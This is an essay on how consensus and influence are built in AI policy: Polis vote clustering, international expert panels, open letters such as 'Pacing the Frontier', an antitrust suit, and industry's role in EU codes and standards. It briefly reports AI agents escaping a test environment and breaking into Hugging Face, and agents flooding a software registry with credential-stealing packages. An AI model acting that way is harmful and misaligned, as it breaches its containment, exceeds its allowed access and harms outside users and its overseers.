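Polis groups people by their votes rather than by the labels used in the example, such as "booster". The software treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension per statement, reduces that space to a two-dimensional map, and groups the people on it into two to five clusters. The 20 boosters in the first panel might form their own cluster or share one with the engineers.

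If Polis combined the boosters with the engineers, the score before smoothing would rise from 0.405 to 0.69 in the first panel and 0.63 in the second. The boosters' doubts would count for less, and the panel's make-up would again affect the result.

The groups are also less stable than they appear in the reports. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recalculated the number of groups for 112 Polis conversations from their final votes and got the reported number in only 70. In most of the others, the recalculation produced more groups. Polis updates its map as votes come in and starts each update from the last one, so the result depends partly on the order of events. Gelauff recommends that organizers redo the analysis once voting has closed, but doesn't argue that the new counts are more accurate.

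Organizers also influence the result. In the 119 conversations Gelauff studied, they wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and about half of the conversations used a setting that hides participants' statements until a moderator approves them. The software also usually shows popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone likes has 121 times the priority of one that everyone dislikes, other things being equal. A statement that gets a few bad early votes may therefore never reach the people who would have liked it. A bug switched off this prioritization between March 2025 and July 2026.

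Blair and colleagues propose scoring statements without fixed groups. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, split the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and check how well the statement being scored does on both sides. Its score is the average over all these splits. On an AI panel, this would mean comparing people who do and don't expect AGI soon, then people who do and don't trust the companies, and so on. In tests on real votes, these scores changed less than those of Polis when many votes were missing. But the splits depend on which statements the conversation contains. If nobody submits one about discrimination, no split will separate the people who care about it from those who don't.

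### Four international expert bodies

Most governments take advice from panels that write reports instead of counting votes. The largest on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February. A team of over 30 people wrote the text, and an advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups reviewed it.

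Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* disagree about a lot. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who both take the risk of extinction seriously. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed a draft. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the advisory panel, and their choices varied. The UK government's membership notice from July 2025 lists Canada's chief science advisor and a professor from the University of São Paulo. The 2026 edition names China among the nominating countries, but not the United States, where most of the frontier AI companies are based.

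The writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gives the chair the final decision if the advisory panel can't agree. Members who still object can have their dissent noted. This gives a lot of power to Bengio, the chair, who has strong views on AI risk, but it also prevents any single government from vetoing a finding it dislikes.

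A disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any of the governments that supported it. More than 100 experts contributed, but that doesn't mean they all agree with what it says. The report also makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps people with such different politics work on it together.

The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. It still covers jobs and sexual images made without consent, but a critic concerned with present harms could fairly complain that some of the most important subjects are missing. It has also dated quickly. Its February estimate was that AI could reliably complete coding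 tasks that take a person about half an hour, while METR's estimate in May was three hours.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is supposed to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for the panel, so the founding resolution didn't specify how it should settle its working methods. The panel's preliminary report includes the disclaimer that "no member endorses every point". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes this as smoothing over differences that the panel exists to show. The criticism seems right, even though 40 people from different disciplines and regions can't realistically be expected to accept every sentence.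 A minister can't learn from a general disclaimer whether two members or twenty rejected a particular finding.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested that an advisory council review the annual report. The council could add footnotes with dissenting opinions. It could also change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote, with the aim of winning political support. The footnotes would make the report more informative, but the votes are riskier because they could let a large majority soften a finding that the scientists consider sound.

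The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities, such as better ways to assess the risks of AI systems and to control them after release. AI boosters can accept these priorities more easily than a new law because research doesn't delay anyone's product. The compilers handled the feedback, so they judged which objections were serious enough to require a change.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries, go furthest towards policy. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. How much this would rule out depends on what counts as approval. The dialogues aren't fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, because Bengio, Russell, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have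 been involved in both.

| Body | Who takes part | What happens to dissent | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers, with advisers nominated by governments | The chair decides, and advisers can have their dissent noted | The state of the evidence |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A general note that no member endorses every point | Evidence and scientific disagreement |
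| Singapore Consensus | Conference participants | The compilers revise the text after feedback | Research priorities |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from China and the West | A participant can decline to sign | Policy proposals |

A legislator could cite the first two to show that a risk is real, but neither shows that experts support a particular bill. The Singapore document is a good argument for funding research. Only the dialogues directly support a legal limit, and they have the narrowest membership of the four.

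### Should a research conference organize consensus?

Before the UN panel was set up, Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that collecting evidence and forming a consensus are separate jobs, and that nobody was doing the second properly for AI. Bommasani, who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks that report should stick to evidence. The paper proposes that consensus be formed by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Unlike California's expert working group, which advised a single state, NeurIPS would speak for researchers around the world.

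The model for expert panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organizations nominate its experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

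Bommasani suggests starting small, with a year-round working group, a special track for policy papers, or public debates with surveys before and after to measure whether people changed their minds. Judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week exercise in 2023, the debates might not change many minds. As with other surveys, the results would also depend on who chose to respond.

Many researchers would object that policy isn't NeurIPS's business. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope, and that the proposal concerns questions that depend on technical knowledge, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy. It would not cover whether governments should regulate AI at all.

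A second objection is that the researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who can't agree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. This answer is convincing for measurement but less so for the most severe risks. Critics of the IPCC say that seeking consensus leads it to focus on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges this and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Experts seeking consensus could therefore say little about the dangers that most worry safety advocates.

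The conference's ties to industry may be a bigger problem. Companies help fund NeurIPS, many of their employees attend, and some help lead it. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this the way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But those conflicts usually involve one reviewer and one paper, and the paper can easily go to someone else. If the question is which models a safety law should cover, everyone who works for a company that builds such models has a conflict.

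That question is one of Bommasani's examples. A Biden-era executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to risk. A conference could compare it with alternatives, such as test results or the number of users, and assess how well each predicts harm and how much it costs to measure. Bommasani accepts that science can't settle how much of that cost companies should have to bear.

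## Open letters and who signs them

The organizers of an open letter can write a text, collect signatures and publish both without a panel or a voting rule. Anyone who dislikes the wording doesn't sign. To judge a letter, a reader has to look at exactly what it requests, who is missing and how officials respond, as well as the number of signatures.

### From a warning to a proposed ban

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. The heads of rival AI companies could sign it partly because it proposed no law, limit or deadline.

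In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right.

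The AI companies didn't join the signatories. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the companies disagree with calls for a ban. The signatures show that fear of superintelligence crosses party and religious lines, but the people who would have to stop building it haven't agreed to stop. The conditions for lifting the proposed ban are also hard to apply. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether 60% support in a poll counts as strong public buy-in.

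The Pro-Human AI Declaration came from a similar coalition. About 90 people from the political left and right, churches and unions met in New Orleans in January 2026. Those groups don't include accelerationists or the frontier AI companies, who are the most likely to object, but the organizers didn't disclose the guest list, so outsiders can't check whether any of them attended. Unions and conservative churches rarely lobby for the same things, so a legislator could reasonably take the declaration as a sign that a bill might win support in both parties. It is weaker evidence that engineers would consider a measure workable. Keeping the guest list secret may have helped people attend, because union members had already criticized their leaders for engaging with AI companies, and some would probably dislike an alliance with political opponents too.

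### What AI company staff asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

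The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later, for instance by letting companies or countries check that a rival had really cut back. They didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Some journalists missed the difference. A CNN story was headlined *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026), while Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, described the request correctly. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

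The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In June, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Who signed it and who didn't

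The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication and over 1,300 by August. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the first day's list, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost half worked at Anthropic.

| Employer | Signatures at publication | Estimated share of staff by that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
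| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The percentages come from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google figure is especially doubtful because he divided the number of signatories from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business, by the number of staff at Google DeepMind. The roughly 96% of employees at the three companies who hadn't signed had not necessarily refused, since many may not have seen the letter before it came out.

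Senior people were much more likely to sign. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the smaller company Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. Sam Altman wasn't among the leading signatories either, although he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

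OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it was not a staff rebellion, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The companies' involvement makes the letter better evidence of what they might accept, but worse evidence of what their employees would say if management hadn't seen the draft. The endorsement could also be taken for a statement against the companies' own interests, since a slowdown might reduce their sales.

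Only employees of AI companies could sign, which excluded unions, civil rights groups and nearly all policy researchers. A few signatories raised some of those groups' concerns anyway. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta mentioned discrimination and privacy violations, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation to protect workers, democracy and the environment, among other things.

### Different reasons for the same request

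By the first evening, 70 signatories had added public comments, and they disagreed about a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought humanity must "coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google feared pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

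The signers also differed on who should hold power. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many slowdown proposals would put AI in a few hands. OpenAI's Vie McCoy assured accelerationist followers that signing didn't mean wanting to stop, and promised to fight a permanent pause.

This is another incompletely theorised agreement. Gao and Moore might well disagree about using the tools if American companies had to slow down first.

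### Praise and the charge of vagueness

Mowshowitz called the letter the most important in years and considered it about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatories. He credited three choices in particular: asking for preparation instead of immediate action, writing "pace" instead of "pause", and not spelling out the full danger. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could therefore all sign.

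Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, went through the text clause by clause. Soares was glad it existed but objected to its opening, which describes a "dramatically better future" that isn't guaranteed. Soares said that if experts were arguing over whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement about it by praising better commutes.

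Soares also noticed that "emerging risks" could mean AI agents hacking companies, which has happened, or AI replacing humanity, which some signatories fear. Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with this version but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

Nolan called the wording "slightly vague", and some signatories had the same complaint. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what the ability to pace AI means. Fist and colleagues pointed out that "pace" could cover many different policies. They also found no specific justification in the letter for its three main claims, which are that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response.

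The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, independent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speedup in overall progress. Employees of AI companies can see internal results that outsiders can't, so their opinions are useful, but they don't disclose those results by signing a letter.

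Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, made a good case for starting with a general request. Song thinks a badly designed system for pacing AI could do more harm than good, and that nobody can safely invent a good one during a crisis. Those concerns favor asking for research first and arguing about thresholds later. But a government could then fund one small study of verification and say it had done what the signatories wanted.

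Two commenters on Mowshowitz's essay disagreed about whether such letters work. One compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and turned out to have little political influence, even though physicists had built the bomb. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, had found that public signals from credible people give policymakers cover to act.

### Two other letters that month

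Different groups of experts published three open letters within about two weeks. The first, "We Must Act Now", was about the economic effects of AI and came from economists including Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. It appeared with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates, and soon had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) describes it as a call for stronger regulation.

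On July 24, the chipmaker Nvidia and other large technology companies signed an open letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The software developer Simon Willison observed that Anthropic was "notably absent". Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". So it apparently agreed with the letter's main request but still didn't sign. In the reply, Amodei stressed dangers such as cyberattacks, biological attacks and powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

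Each group could find impressive experts, so a legislator can't decide which letter to act on from a long list of names alone. It helps to ask whether the requests conflict. A government could regulate AI's economic effects, keep open-weight models legal and pay for research into pacing, all at once. The conflict would come later if the government wanted to use the pacing tools, because a deal among a few companies would achieve much less if anyone could download a nearly equivalent model and keep improving it. Axios reported that open-weight models from China are closing the gap with the best American ones.

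### How officials responded

The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. The clearest official reply came on September 3 from five state legislators in New York, Illinois and California who had sponsored their states' AI safety laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on the frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it. The employees had asked the federal government to act, but the legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

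President Trump rejected the calls for regulation that the companies' leaders made in September. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, treated the alarm as a political ploy. Jacob Coxon, who signed the letter, had resigned from Anthropic and set off much of that month's debate. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

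### The antitrust suit

The companies' support for slowing down also led to a lawsuit. On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress in favor of safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, and asked to represent other subscribers. They argue that the companies are violating antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which makes subscriptions less valuable, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report.

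The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to *Pacing the Frontier*. This part of their case looks weak because the signatories were asking the government for help, and the plaintiffs say they oppose a private agreement, not companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. The September exchange is closer to a private agreement, though saying publicly that a slowdown would be good isn't obviously an agreement to slow down.

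Some of the employees had expected this trouble. Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination when she signed in July. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. Five state legislators had just asked the companies for a private agreement of the kind the plaintiffs considered illegal.

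### OpenAI and Anthropic argue over a limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). In November he proposed limits for the whole industry and a way to measure them, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

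A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Brockman also funds a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, which is compatible with the proposal because companies would agree on the limits among themselves, without a law.

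Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so a lower number means better prediction. A limit would presumably forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

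Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and gets rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more powerful.

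Kaplan's objection is strong if perplexity is the only measure. But rivals can calculate perplexity on the same text and compare results, so it might still be useful alongside tests of what models can do. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They agreed in July that the world needed tools for pacing AI, but four months later they disagreed about one of the first tools proposed.

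### Breadth against precision

Of the letters here, the one calling for a ban on superintelligence had by far the most signatures, and its request was among the strictest, so a precise demand did not necessarily attract fewer signatures.

| Text | Who supported it | What would satisfy the request |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Heads of rival AI companies and many scientists | Unclear, since a "priority" could mean anything |
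| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Over 50,000 people, but not the AI companies | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it |
| Open-weight letter, July 2026 | Nvidia and other technology companies, but not Anthropic | Open-weight models stay legal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Over 1,300 employees of rival AI companies | Unclear, since many kinds of research might count |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | One company | Rival companies accept a measured limit |

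The trade-off between precision and broad support appears when the signatories would have to obey the rule themselves. Most of the people who signed the 2025 statement don't build AI, so a ban would have little direct effect on them. Nvidia and its co-signatories could also be precise, because keeping open-weight models legal required no sacrifice from them. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that might one day slow the work of the employees who signed it, and it got broad support by leaving open when and how anyone would use those tools. When OpenAI suggested a specific measure, it had no co-signatories, and a leading rival objected within days.

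## Who writes Europe's codes and technical standards

In the European Union, companies, academics and campaigners help to write documents that determine how a company shows it has obeyed the law, which makes these documents harder for companies to ignore than an open letter. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models and on technical standards for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, schools and courts use. Arguments about industry's influence on such texts began earlier, with a set of non-binding guidelines.

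### The 2019 ethics guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* counts 52 members, 23 of them from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. Lobbying associations brought industry's total to 26, half the group. Consumer and civil rights organizations had ten seats, and four members were experts in ethics. The software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, a lobby group it belonged to, and the expert group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

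Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final text refers to "tensions" between principles and contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

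Ursula Pachl of the consumer organization BEUC gave a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes from people who opposed the removal.

Academics as well as industry pushed for deletions. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, including AI so intelligent that it escapes human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed in, and the section shrank to a footnote recording that many members thought such risks unrealistic.

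In *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, the philosopher Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". But he also called them the best in the world on the subject, in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Legislators later restored at least one of the red lines by banning social scoring in the AI Act.

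### Drafting the Code of Practice

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models some broad duties and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Work on the code began in September 2024 under the Commission's AI Office. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Participants joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, ran the groups and wrote the drafts. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

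Participants commented on each draft but didn't vote, and the chairs decided what to change, much as Bengio does for the *International AI Safety Report*. The companies that make the models also had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. In January 2025, when only early drafts existed, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that these companies would do most of the work. That probably overstates their role, since the chairs controlled the text. Still, a company can more easily persuade the chairs that a measure is unworkable when no critic is there to disagree.

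In the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, the chairs listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. In the third, from March 2025, they moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final Code, published on July 10, 2025, requires companies to assess four specific risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they make the first judgment about whether discrimination is one of them.

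A reasonable argument for the change is that a biased hiring tool harms people through a particular product, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk products. The argument against it is that thousands of products can run on one model and inherit its bias. Either way, the compulsory list suits safety advocates better than present-harms critics. Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice a few months later when they left bias out of their second edition.

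OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has promised them "increased trust", according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The Code is also stricter on incident reporting than a literal reading of the Act. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which include serious harm to property, but lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. On that reading, the Act didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI did tell the AI Office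 about the break-in. It didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The companies accepted a text that goes further than the statute clearly requires, which counts against the claim that they simply wrote their own rules, though they kept some freedom to interpret it. The Commission could give the Code "general validity" across the EU, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked how the Commission will decide whether to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

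### What a harmonized standard does

The Act requires any remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights from high-risk systems to be "acceptable", but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The Commission asks private standards organizations to fill in such details. A company that follows the resulting "harmonized standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators treat it as having met the matching legal requirement. It may prove compliance another way, but that is more work and less certain. For most high-risk systems, the company checks its own compliance.

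The EU has used such standards since the 1980s for products like toys and medical devices. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never used them to certify respect for fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how fast a doll burns, but no equivalent test shows how much bias in a hiring system is too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, doubts that the standards will answer the legal and political questions the Act leaves open. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, warned that a company could complete every required step for finding bias and still sell a harmful system.

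### How JTC 21 reaches agreement

CEN and CENELEC, two organizations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, formed a committee on AI called JTC 21 in 2021. A standard normally goes through these stages:

1. Experts in a working group write a draft by consensus. They speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.
2. The national bodies collect comments from anyone interested, in a "public enquiry".
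3. The national bodies vote. Each takes its position from a "mirror committee" of experts at home.
4. The Commission compares the standard with the Act. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity apply.
5. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

Standards bodies consider consensus reached when no important interest keeps up its opposition, which is hard to judge when people don't know whom the others represent. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realizing that "they all have the same line manager". A company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, and consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them. Microsoft employees have regularly headed at least three national delegations.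 They must present the position their national committee agreed on, but they also help to shape it.

Writing standards takes a great deal of time, and most experts pay their own travel costs. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. Drafting often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as risk management can submit it as the starting point for discussion. Engineers whose employers treat standards meetings as part of the job can keep participating for years, while one newcomer from a nonprofit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

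The EU tries to compensate by funding four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not just AI. None of the four can vote, but they do have some influence. Small Business Standards (SBS) runs the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on making the committee more inclusive.

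### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues had tagged or described as members, and found a few more through conference biographies. It identified 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
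| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. The group acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership, but saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises the role. Consultants may be overrepresented, however, because they have more reason than civil servants to promote their expertise on LinkedIn.

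The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the committee's membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the share from industry and consultancies was between 39% (if none of the 57 missing members worked for them) and 68% (if all did).

The count is weaker evidence for the group's more specific claim that large American technology companies dominate. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, or about 13 people, the same number as represented civil society. More than half worked for European companies. The claim therefore depends mainly on interviews about who attends, who writes and who coordinates, and many of the interviewees were anonymous.

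In the same January 2025 reply, the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based the new figure on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group had sent out in March 2025. The results are on a platform that outsiders can't use, so the public can't see how many people answered or who counted as "independent". The classification could matter a lot, since moving the 24 consultants out of the industry column in Corporate Europe Observatory's count would cut industry's share from 55% to 38%.

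CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that their efforts to be open went beyond what was customary, citing the public enquiry, a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They did not defend the committee's make-up. Their rules keep working documents private, and under their code of conduct participants are not to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. The Commission has also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the two organizations commercially.

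### The dispute over an international standard

The longest known dispute in JTC 21 was about quality management. Many companies wanted Europe to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Companies that already followed it would then have had little left to do. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the law, because it covers how an organization runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. "Risk" also means different things in the two texts. In the international standard it means risk to the organization, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit. In the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

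The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what matched the Act and replacing the rest. The Commission also ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for this purpose. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The companies that wanted to simply adopt the international standard lost, but their earlier work still shaped the result, because the committee was editing a document that industry had largely written.

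### Delay, and where the standards stand

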